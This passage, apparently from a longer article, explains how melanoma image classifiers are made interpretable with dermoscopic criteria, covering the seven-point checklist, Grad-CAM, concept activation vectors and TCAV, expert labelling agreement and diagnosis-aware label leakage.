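# Dermatologist-like and concept-based explanations for melanoma classifiers

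## Dermoscopic criteria and why classifiers are explained with them

A melanoma classifier is a computer program that estimates from a photograph whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a skin cancer. Most classifiers give a diagnosis without a reason. Some also name features that a dermatologist would cite, such as an atypical pigment network, streaks or regression structures. Researchers call these explanations dermatologist-like or concept-based. In machine learning, a "concept" is a human-named property that a model learns to detect. The features come from dermoscopy, in which the skin is examined through a magnifying, specially lit lens, and dermatologists have scored them by hand since at least the 1990s.

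### Melanomas, nevi and the dermatoscope

Melanoma starts in the melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. A nevus, or mole, is a benign growth of the same cells, which is largely why the two look alike. Melanoma causes most skin cancer deaths worldwide, and a good prognosis depends on finding it and cutting it out early (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). Removing every doubtful mole would scar many healthy people.

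The dermatoscope is a handheld device with a light source and, usually, tenfold magnification. According to *Advances in melanoma*, its most important feature is polarised light, which makes the horny outer layer of the skin translucent and the structures underneath visible. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies, which found that experienced dermatologists had 5.7 times higher odds of diagnosing melanoma correctly with dermoscopy than with the naked eye.

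Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a human or machine reader tells melanomas from nevi. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the reader recognises, and specificity is the share of nevi that the reader recognises. In the same meta-analysis, experienced dermatologists reached a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3%, inexperienced dermatologists 78.0% and 69.5%, and primary care physicians 49.5% and 91.3%. The primary care physicians therefore missed about half the melanomas but seldom mistook a nevus for a melanoma.

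Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and most of the studies discussed below use it because melanomas are usually the minority. If a set contains 10 melanomas and 90 nevi, a program that always answers "nevus" is right on 90 of the 100 lesions, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity. A program that correctly identifies 8 of the melanomas and 63 of the nevi is right on only 71 lesions, but its balanced accuracy is 75%, the average of 80% and 70%.

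Early melanomas are hard to diagnose because they are small and the structures that distinguish a melanoma may not have formed yet. De Rosa, Russo and colleagues report in *Seven Point Checklist* that about one melanoma in ten shows no clear-cut sign of malignancy at the first examination. Many harmless moles also have features that look suspicious.

### The criteria

A dermoscopic criterion is a named visual feature of a lesion that counts for or against melanoma. The descriptions here mostly follow *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020), which takes its definitions from a consensus conference of the International Society of Dermoscopy.

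The pigment network looks like a net of brown thread just under the skin's surface. If the threads are even in colour, thickness and spacing, the network is typical and suggests a nevus. An atypical network has thick dark threads in some places and thin pale ones in others, with holes of different sizes. It is a clue to melanoma, though many dysplastic nevi (moles with an unusual appearance) also have one.

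Streaks are dark lines that run outwards at the edge of the lesion like spokes. Dermatologists call those that end in a small bulb pseudopods. Streaks around the whole edge usually indicate a nevus, while streaks concentrated in one part of it suggest melanoma. Distribution also matters for dots and globules, which are specks and larger rounded clumps of pigment. Dots in the centre or along the lines of the network are regular and harmless, but uneven globules scattered near the border are a warning sign. A blotch is a dark, structureless patch that counts as irregular when, for instance, it is off-centre.

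The blue-white veil is a structureless blue area under a whitish haze. Regression structures are white, scar-like areas and fine blue-grey grains resembling ground pepper, which appear where part of the lesion seems to have faded. De Rosa and colleagues attribute the white areas to fibrous tissue and the grains to melanophages, cells that have taken up pigment. They advise excision whenever regression covers more than half of the lesion.

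Blood vessels matter most in pink lesions, which have little pigment to judge. In these lesions, vessels that appear as dots or irregular lines are suspicious even without any other sign. Finally, asymmetry covers both the lesion's outline and the distribution of colours and structures inside it. A lesion is asymmetric if its halves on either side of an axis don't match.

All of these definitions are imprecise. For example, they include no threshold for how thick a thread must be before the network is atypical. Experts often disagree about whether a criterion is present.

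### Adding the criteria up

The seven-point checklist, which Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues published in 1998, turns the criteria into a score. They compared 117 melanomas with 225 atypical nevi and calculated an odds ratio for each criterion, which is the odds of melanoma among lesions that have it divided by the odds among lesions that lack it. Criteria with a ratio above 5 were classed as major and given two points, and the rest were classed as minor and given one.

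| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 |
| Irregular blotches | 1 |
| Regression structures | 1 |

A total of 3 or more makes the lesion suspicious. For example, a brown spot on someone's back might have a network that is coarse and dark on the left and faint on the right (2 points), and a few uneven globules at the lower edge (1 point). If it has no other features on the list, its total is 3 and it should be removed. Without the globules, its total would be 2 and it would not be removed.

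That second outcome worried dermatologists, and a later revision lowered the threshold so that any single criterion is enough. De Rosa and colleagues show a lesion that illustrates the reason for the change. It has only regression structures, so it scores 1 under the original rule, but it was a melanoma in situ, the earliest stage. The lower threshold also leads to more surgery on harmless moles.

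De Rosa and colleagues give the checklist a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75% at its original threshold. Other sets of lesions have produced very different figures. *Comparative Analysis of Diagnostic Techniques for Melanoma Detection* cites a study by Skvara and colleagues in which the same threshold had a sensitivity of 11.1% and a specificity of 95.2%. Lesion size probably explains part of the difference. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, the revised checklist detected 98.31% of melanomas wider than 5 mm but only 60% of the smaller ones. The effect of size isn't settled, though, because the same paper cites an earlier series in which 22 of 24 such small melanomas reached the stricter threshold of 3. A classifier that reproduced the checklist perfectly would show the same variation in accuracy.

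There are other ways to use the criteria. In pattern analysis, the dermatologist judges the overall arrangement of the lesion (a net, a field of globules, a starburst, a uniform patch) and weighs the details against it without calculating a score. The ABCD rule of dermoscopy computes a weighted score from asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures. The checklist has been popular with beginners, and some evidence supports that preference. De Rosa and colleagues report that when 16 physicians new to dermoscopy tried several methods on 20 lesions, the checklist gave higher sensitivity even before any training. A different, naked-eye checklist of the same name, printed in *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, scores features such as growth, itching and bleeding.

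A checklist score carries its own reasons. A colleague who doubts the 3 can look for the globules.

### What a classifier outputs, and how Grad-CAM maps it

An image classifier's score comes without such reasons. The classifier is usually a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each pass small filters over the previous layer's output. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever some pattern occurs in the image. The last layers condense these maps into one score per diagnosis, and a rescaling step makes the scores add up to 1, for example 0.83 for melanoma and 0.17 for nevus. The 0.83 is computed using millions of learned weights, none of which is labeled with a dermoscopic criterion such as "streaks".

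The common remedy is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the photograph, and one of the most widely used methods for making one is Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the map from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still keep track of position in the image. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the network's score for class $c$, here melanoma, before rescaling. The method first computes the gradient of the score at every position, meaning how much the melanoma score would change if that one value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ positions, which gives each feature map a single weight:

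$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −1. Where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the heatmap is bright. Where their values are 4 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, and the heatmap is dark. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the regions that support the class in question.

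In the networks tested, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the photograph. The method is popular largely because it is convenient. It needs no retraining, no change to the network and no labels from dermatologists, and it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image.

### The complaint against heat maps

A heat map shows which region of an image raised a classifier's melanoma score but leaves the user to guess why. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. In a case like the one they describe, a dermatologist finds irregular globules in the highlighted region and concludes that the classifier diagnosed melanoma because of them. Dermatologists will tend to choose the explanation that fits what they already believe, which is confirmation bias. The region might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, both of which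 are known to correlate with the diagnosis in image collections, and the map would look the same. If the region contains nothing of diagnostic interest, the user has no clue why the score rose.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two heat maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially alike, so they don't explain why a network would choose one class over the other. Selvaraju and colleagues' heat map easily finds the cat in a picture, but they acknowledge that its low resolution leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they combine it with a finer-grained method to show the stripes.

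The problem is worse for skin lesions. A car's headlights and tyres are in different places, so a highlighted region at least suggests a part. In a lesion, as Lucieri and colleagues observe, the structures that matter for diagnosis overlap and spread across the whole image. A pigment network, a veil and a few globules can all occupy the same square millimetre.

This is the main reason for explaining classifiers with dermoscopic criteria. "Irregular globules, lower left" is a claim that a dermatologist can check against the lesion, and it can turn out to be wrong. Researchers can also measure how far a classifier's list agrees with an expert's. They use the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items on the two lists:

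$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If a dermatologist marks three criteria (an atypical network, irregular streaks and regression structures) and the classifier reports two (an atypical network and a blue-white veil), the lists share one criterion, and the Dice coefficient is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The coefficient ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The same formula works for two regions drawn on an image, with pixels in place of criteria.

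Agreement of this kind, or overlap, differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation identifies what determined the output. A classifier could print exactly the dermatologist's list even if it based its decision on the pen mark.

### Interpretable models, or better testing?

Grad-CAM is a post hoc explanation, meaning that researchers produce it after the classifier is trained, without changing how the classifier computes its output. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose own computation serves as the explanation. The seven-point checklist is a very simple example. For images, a designer can build a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts the criteria and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone.

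Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions call for models of this second kind. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Agreement on outputs is also not enough, because two models can give the same answers from different features. In her criminal justice example, an explanation model may use a defendant's race even though the original used only age and criminal record, which correlate with race.

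Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reasons that a finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes an interpretable one. She admits that finding it can take heavy computation and much expert time. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of prior arrests. For images she relies mainly on prototype networks, which classify a bird by comparing its parts with stored parts of training images. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, but bird photographs differ considerably from images of early melanomas, so the result may not carry over. Chanda and colleagues, who share her worry about heat maps, still list an unfavourable trade-off between interpretability and accuracy among the likely reasons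 why so few dermatology researchers build interpretable models.

Ghassemi and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the failings of post hoc explanation. Their position, as Chanda and colleagues report it, is that thorough validation can establish whether a classifier is reliable without the problems that explanations introduce. Validation here means testing the classifier on images not used to train it, both from the source of its training data (internal) and from other sources (external).

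One of Rudin's own examples partly supports this view. Zech and colleagues found that a network reading chest x-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of x-ray machine. Rudin believes that an interpretable model, or even a post hoc explanation, would have exposed the fault. But testing the network at a hospital with different machines could also expose it, and would show how much it reduced accuracy.

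Chanda and colleagues answer that validation is necessary but not enough for clinicians to have good reasons to trust a system. This argument has some merit, because a validated balanced accuracy of 80% is an average, and a dermatologist cannot tell from it whether the advice on a particular lesion is wrong. An explanation could help with that if it looks different when the classifier is wrong. For years, hardly anyone tested whether explanations help clinicians in this way.

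Hauser, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition*, reviewed 37 studies published between January 2017 and October 2021. Nineteen simply applied an existing explanation method to a classifier. Only three measured people's performance and confidence when they worked with an explained system. Chanda and colleagues counted 29 studies on dermoscopic images in the same review, of which 27 used post hoc methods and two used methods that were interpretable by design. Those two may also count as post hoc in the sense used here. Both relied on concept activation vectors or a variant of them, which are directions in a network's internal representation that separate images with a concept from images without it. Researchers can fit such vectors to a network that someone else has already trained, as Lucieri and colleagues did. Both studies also described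 what the network had learned across a whole dataset, which is of little use to a doctor with one patient.

The balance has since shifted somewhat towards explanations in concepts familiar to dermatologists. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found 26 papers on explained classifiers for skin cancer published from 2019 to 2024. Eight gave textual explanations in such concepts, while seven used Grad-CAM, which was still the most common image-based technique. Allen and colleagues say the main drawback of these textual explanations is that experts first have to label hundreds of images with the dermoscopic criteria.

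## How experts label the criteria, and how far they agree

A network can learn to report irregular streaks only from images already labeled for them. A few recent systems get these labels from image-text models, but most rely on dermatologists who label the images one at a time. Disagreement between dermatologists limits what a network can learn from their labels.

### The labelled collections

The PH² database, from the Hospital Pedro Hispano in Matosinhos, Portugal, holds 200 dermoscopic images: 80 common nevi, 80 atypical nevi and 40 melanomas. An expert dermatologist assessed each lesion's asymmetry, colours, pigment network, dots and globules, streaks, regression areas and blue-white veil.

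The *7-point criteria evaluation Database* (derm7pt) has 1,011 cases, each with a dermoscopic image, an ordinary clinical photograph, a diagnosis and a label for every item on the seven-point checklist. Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues, including the checklist's originator, Argenziano, described it in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets* (2018).

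Researchers often pool PH² and derm7pt, but the two datasets' labels don't quite match. Lucieri and colleagues point out that PH² does not separate regular from irregular streaks, although only irregular streaks count towards melanoma. derm7pt does separate them, but it has no label for asymmetry. Some criteria are also rare. Lucieri and colleagues count only 25 images in PH² with regression structures and 30 with streaks.

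Labels like these mostly record whether a criterion is present, but not where it is. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public image archive and an annual competition, supplies some of these locations. According to dermoscopedia's *ISIC project*, recognised skin cancer experts have marked dermoscopic features on a subset of the archive. The attribute masks of the 2018 competition are markings of this kind, and each mask shows which pixels belong to one feature.

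*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) covers skin disease in general. Its 3,886 images are clinical photographs taken without a dermatoscope, so its 48 concepts are terms such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". One dermatologist with six years' experience labelled the images. A colleague reviewed the existing labels on 323 of them and accepted 97.6%, but this check could not reveal concepts that the first dermatologist had missed. Two more dermatologists then labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time.

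The 94% agreement is less impressive if it includes concepts that neither labeller ticked. If two labellers each tick 3 of the 48 concepts for an image, with none in common, they still agree on the other 42, or 87.5% of the list.

### The set that Chanda and colleagues made

Chanda and colleagues considered PH² and derm7pt too small to include enough rare lesions, or enough lesions on the face, palms and soles, where special criteria apply. They started with every biopsy-confirmed melanoma and nevus in HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. This gave them 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions.

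They then compiled a list of criteria from published sources, revised it after comments from dermatologists and had a panel of specialists approve it. Ten criteria count for melanoma and eight for a nevus:

| Melanoma criteria | Nevus criteria |
|---|---|
| Thick net-like or branched lines | Only one pattern and only one colour |
| Off-centre structureless area (any colour except skin colour, white or grey) | Symmetrical combination of patterns or colours |
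| Grey patterns | Asymmetrical combination of several patterns or colours, without any melanoma criterion |
| Blood vessels of several shapes | Blood vessels of one shape |
| Pseudopods or radial lines along part of the edge | Pseudopods or radial lines around the whole edge |
| Parallel lines on the skin ridges (palms and soles) | Parallel lines in the furrows (palms and soles) |
| Pigment extending beyond a scar (after an earlier excision) | Pigment confined to the scar (after an earlier excision) |
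| Black dots or globules near the edge | Melanoma simulator |
| White lines or white structureless area | |
| Pigment invading the openings of hair follicles (face) | |

Fourteen board-certified dermatologists labelled the images. For each image, they received the confirmed diagnosis, chose the criteria that explained it, and outlined the region where each criterion appeared. One of them labelled all 3,611 images, and the other 13 labelled between 200 and 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two labellers. Chanda and colleagues merged the labels by union, meaning a criterion counts as present if any of the lesion's labellers chose it.

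### Streaks or radial lines

The list has no "streaks" or "blue-white veil" because these terms belong to the metaphoric vocabulary, one of two competing vocabularies in dermoscopy. Metaphoric terms name a structure after something it resembles, such as a veil or a leaf. Descriptive terms build on five basic elements, such as lines, and add their colour and arrangement. "Streaks" in the metaphoric vocabulary are "radial lines at the lesion margin" in the descriptive one. Metaphors are easy to remember, but *Dermoscopic Patterns of Genodermatoses* notes that they can be ambiguous.

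The International Society of Dermoscopy tried to standardize dermoscopic terminology at its third consensus conference. In a survey of its members, 23.5% preferred descriptive terms, 20.1% preferred metaphoric ones, and 56.5% used both. *Standardization of terminology in dermoscopy/dermatoscopy* (Zalaudek, 2016) reports that the experts accepted both vocabularies, proposed a shared dictionary, asked for definitions of the metaphors, and discouraged new ones.

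The vocabularies divide up the lesion differently, so a classifier trained on one collection can't simply be scored against the other. For example, derm7pt has a single item for regression structures. In Chanda and colleagues' list, the white scar-like areas fall under "white lines or white structureless area", while the peppering of blue-grey grains would most naturally go under "grey patterns". Chanda and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing one vocabulary may alienate dermatologists who learned the other.

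### Measuring agreement

Studies of agreement usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of lesions on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two dermatologists each mark regression in 10 of 100 lesions, and 4 of those lesions are the same. They agree on these 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.88. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, even though they agreed on 88% of the lesions.

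In *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003), Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues asked 40 experienced users of dermoscopy to assess 108 lesions over the internet, and later had them reassess 20 of the lesions. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (2022), Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues had five blinded observers assess 200 images, about half of them melanomas.

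*Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) had the largest group of participants. It analysed answers on 477 lesions from 130 people, including 73 dermatologists and 24 general practitioners. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

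| Checklist item | Argenziano and colleagues, between experts (kappa) | Argenziano and colleagues, same expert twice (kappa) | Carrera and colleagues (intraclass correlation) | Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Atypical vessels | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.21 (any streaks) | 0.45 (streaks or pseudopods) |
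| Irregular dots or globules | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.14, depending on type and colour | 0.38 (globules only) |
| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Agreement between readers stays below 0.5 for every item in all three studies. The experts in 2003 agreed with themselves considerably better than with one another, which suggests that each dermatologist has their own fairly stable definition of, say, an irregular blotch. The perfect self-agreement of 1.00 for vessels probably reflects how seldom the experts saw any. Disagreement remains even when readers are compared with a benchmark reader. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compared six dermatologists with a seventh who had over 20 years' experience, and none of the six exceeded a kappa of 0.60 on the atypical network.

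Carrera and colleagues found the lowest agreement on most items, partly because of the study's design. The tutorials were optional, participants used their own screens, and most of the lesions were hard cases. Participants also had to check each lesion against a very long list of features.

Readers agree more about the overall organisation of a lesion. In Carrera and colleagues' study, agreement on architectural disorder (how chaotic the whole lesion looks) was 0.43, about twice the figure for atypical network. Architectural disorder was also the criterion most strongly associated with melanoma. Lesions with marked disorder had 6.6 times the odds of melanoma of lesions with none. In 2003, agreement on symmetry of pattern had reached a kappa of 0.57. Derm7pt has no label for asymmetry, so it leaves out one of the features on which experts agree most.

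Explicit rules may also improve agreement. *Classifying dermoscopic patterns of naevi in a case-control study of melanoma* (McWhirter, Duffy and colleagues, 2017) reports high agreement between observers who sorted nevi by written rules of appearance. But sorting a whole nevus as net-like or globular is easier than judging whether its globules are irregular, and it is unclear how much such rules would help with the harder task.

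The experts in 2003 agreed more on the diagnosis than on the individual criteria. Their kappa was 0.47 for the checklist's final result, slightly higher than for any of its seven items, and 0.55 for diagnosis by pattern analysis. Carrera and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that dermatologists may diagnose from the overall impression and then look for criteria that fit. To limit this, they asked their participants to mark criteria without giving a diagnosis.

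### Explaining a known answer

Chanda and colleagues told their labellers the diagnosis, because someone who mistook a melanoma for a nevus would have chosen nevus criteria to explain it, and the label would have been useless. But the labellers were then justifying an answer they already had, and the procedure doesn't show which criteria they would have seen without knowing the diagnosis.

The nevus criterion "melanoma simulator" describes a benign lesion that looks like a melanoma. It is the only nevus criterion that fits a lesion with distinct melanoma features, since all the others imply that those features are absent. Nobody can apply it from the image alone, because a reader who sees melanoma features and doesn't know the biopsy result has good reason to call the lesion a melanoma.

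Two lesions can have the same coarse, dark network on one side but be labelled differently. The labeller ticks "thick net-like or branched lines" if the lesion is a melanoma, but can tick "melanoma simulator" instead if it is a nevus. A model trained on these labels has to describe the same visible structure in two ways, which it can only do by finding some other sign of the diagnosis. Its output for "thick lines" then means something closer to "thick lines in a lesion that is probably melanoma". This is a form of leakage, because the label carries information about the diagnosis beyond the criterion it names.

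Chanda and colleagues report that one labeller chose "melanoma simulator" for most nevus images. This labeller was probably the dermatologist who labelled the whole set, since none of the others saw more than 300 lesions. "Melanoma simulator" became the explanation that the finished system gave most often for a nevus.

Merging by union made it easier for one labeller's habits to affect the final labels. Suppose each of two labellers misses a criterion in 30% of the lesions that have it and wrongly ticks it in 10% of those that don't. If their errors are independent, the merged label misses the criterion in only 9% of lesions that have it (0.3 × 0.3) but wrongly includes it in 19% of those that don't (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Union is suitable when missed features are the main concern. It also erases disagreement, because a criterion marked by one labeller is recorded the same way as one marked by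 both. Carrera and colleagues had a median of 12 readers per lesion, so they could use a stricter rule and counted a criterion as present when at least half of the readers had marked it.

### What a model learns from such labels

Random disagreement between labellers is less of a problem for training than consistent bias. If labellers differ over borderline globules in no particular direction, a network trained on enough images will tend towards their average opinion. Biases that come from labellers' consistent habits or from knowing the diagnosis do not average out, so the network learns them as if they were properties of the skin.

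Label noise does more damage in testing than in training, because the test labels are equally unreliable. A classifier that disagrees with one dermatologist about a blotch may agree with another, so low overlap between a system's criteria and a clinician's is weak evidence that the system is wrong. Very high agreement with the labels would also be suspicious, because a network that matches a labeller much better than other experts do has probably picked up that labeller's habits or the diagnosis.

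Blind labelling would solve part of this problem. Dermatologists would mark every criterion as present or absent before learning the diagnosis, and researchers would add the biopsy result afterwards. This would largely remove Chanda and colleagues' concern about misdiagnosis, because the labellers would no longer be explaining a diagnosis. The "melanoma simulator" label would disappear, and a coarse network would get the same label in a nevus as in a melanoma.

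If experts labelled the criteria without knowing the diagnosis, the criteria would also separate melanomas from nevi less cleanly. In Carrera and colleagues' study, readers who did not have the diagnosis reported an atypical network in 49.1% of their assessments of melanomas and 38.4% of their assessments of nevi. When Carrera and colleagues applied the seven-point checklist to the criteria that at least half of the readers had marked, it had a sensitivity of 70.6% and a specificity of 57.5%, a balanced accuracy of about 64%. The lesions were unusually difficult, so the figure would be higher in an ordinary clinic. Still, if a classifier diagnoses only through criteria labelled without the diagnosis, those criteria may be less informative than diagnosis-aware labels suggest.

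Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that blinding has a limit. Readers who aren't told the diagnosis can still guess it at a glance, and the guess may influence which criteria they mark.

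## Reading criteria out of a classifier that has already been trained

Researchers can use labelled images such as those in derm7pt to teach a new network the criteria or to examine a network trained without criterion labels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual post hoc method. It finds a criterion's direction in the network's internal representation, called the concept activation vector, and then tests whether the melanoma score rises along it.

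### Finding the direction

To study how a trained network represents irregular streaks, a researcher collects images that have them and images that don't. The sets can be small, and Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images of a concept. She runs every image through the network and records the activations of one layer, which are the list of numbers the layer produces. Each image is now a point in a space with one dimension per number.

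Next she fits a linear separator, a flat boundary that divides the streak images from the others as well as possible. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the streak side.

In a hypothetical layer with only two numbers per image, the streak images might cluster around (5, 4) and the others around (1, 1). If both clusters are round and equally large, the best boundary runs halfway between them. Its normal points from the centre of the other images to the centre of the streak images, in the direction (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) after division by its length of 5.

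### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

The existence of a direction doesn't show that it affects the diagnosis. Write $f(x)$ for the layer's activations on image $x$, $h$ for the part of the network that turns these activations into a melanoma score (before rescaling), and $v_C$ for the concept activation vector of criterion $C$. The sensitivity of the melanoma score to the criterion is

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

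The gradient $\nabla h$ has one entry per activation, as in Grad-CAM. Its dot product with $v_C$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move towards "irregular streaks".

If the gradient for one image is (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so making the image more streak-like would raise its melanoma score. For another image with the gradient (0.1, −0.3), the sensitivity is 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10, so the same change would lower the score.

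The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of images in a class $X$, here the melanomas, whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

If 8 of 10 melanomas have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so 0.001 counts as much as 5. Sensitivity is also hypothetical, so it can be positive for a melanoma that has no streaks.

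Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a problem where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on photographs of things such as cabs, with captions printed in the images, then removed the captions to measure how much each network depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. Fifty people who looked at heat maps for the same kind of network correctly identified whether the caption or the pictured object mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But a caption and a cab are much easier to tell apart than two criteria in one lesion.

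### What a competition network had learned

Lucieri and colleagues applied the method to a dermoscopy network that RECOD, a Brazilian laboratory, had trained on 9,640 images for a 2017 competition. The network distinguishes melanoma, nevus and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth. They fitted directions in one of its layers, using 823 melanomas and nevi from derm7pt and, separately, the images in PH². They repeated each fit 20 times on different random splits.

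With derm7pt, the separators for all the criteria were more accurate than separators fitted to random labels, although Lucieri and colleagues concede that the accuracies were not very high. With PH², many were only slightly more accurate than the random-label separators, probably because few images had the criterion. Lucieri and colleagues discarded PH² criteria whose separators were less than 55% accurate.

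The TCAV scores agreed with textbook criteria. Atypical pigment network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and blue-white veil all pushed the prediction towards melanoma. A typical network, regular streaks and regular dots and globules pushed it towards nevus. In PH², asymmetry about two axes and three or more colours also pushed it towards melanoma. Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the network uses disease-related concepts much as dermatologists do.

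Most of the criteria that pushed the classifier towards melanoma also pushed it towards seborrheic keratosis, which fits that conclusion less well. Lucieri and colleagues point out that these growths can also have dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures. Another possible explanation is that the directions partly encode "not a nevus", since the images used to derive them included only melanomas and nevi.

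### From a whole dataset to one lesion

A TCAV score is mainly useful to developers. In Kim and colleagues' study of a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the score for the mild grade was high for a sign that doctors associate with the moderate grade, and the network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. But if irregular streaks have a TCAV score of 0.9 for melanoma, a doctor still doesn't know whether her patient's lesion has streaks, or whether it is among the 10% of melanomas in which the streak direction lowers the network's melanoma score.

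*ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to single lesions. It measures how far a lesion's activations lie on the criterion's side of the separator and uses two thresholds to label the criterion "absent", "moderate evidence" or "strong evidence". It then uses the sign of the sensitivity for the predicted diagnosis to determine whether the criterion counts for or against that diagnosis. A template combines the two results into a sentence, listing criteria that count against the diagnosis after the word "despite".

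In one example, the classifier misclassified a lesion as a nevus, but the text listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-white veil as evidence against that diagnosis. A dermatologist would then have good reason to re-examine the lesion.

ExAID also maps where each criterion appears in the image. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) developed these maps in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*. They slid a black patch across the image and recorded how the criterion's score changed. The map shows the regions where covering the image changed the score most. ExAID uses a blurred patch with soft edges instead, because the sharp edges of a black patch can themselves disturb the network.

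This approach depends on how well the separators detect the criteria. Lucieri and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is the Dice coefficient between the images the separator picks out and those the labellers picked out. They averaged it over the "present" and "absent" classes, so random guessing gives roughly 50% when the two are equally common.

| Criterion | derm7pt and PH² test images | ISIC 2016 | ISIC 2017 |
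|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 78.7% | – | 50.4% |
| Blue-white veil | 71.7% | – | – |
| Streaks | 70.9% | 56.5% | 51.8% |
| Dots and globules | 63.1% | 53.0% | – |
| Regression structures | 59.4% | – | – |

On images from other collections, the separators did little better than guessing. Lucieri and colleagues mostly blame differences in labelling, as well as image artefacts. The maps often highlighted slightly different regions from those the experts marked, and some had stray spots outside the lesion. The system mistook one blue nevus for a melanoma and cited a blue-white veil. Lucieri and colleagues noticed that explanations with wrong criteria tended to contain more "moderate" findings and more contradictions, which could warn a doctor, but they based this on a few examples. No doctors had yet evaluated the explanations.

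### MelanomaNet

Such explanations sometimes receive little checking, as in *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025). This system combined a classifier for eight diagnoses with heat maps, uncertainty estimates and concept activation vectors for asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and large diameter. The classifier was 85.61% accurate on 3,800 test images and recognised 74.5% of the melanomas.

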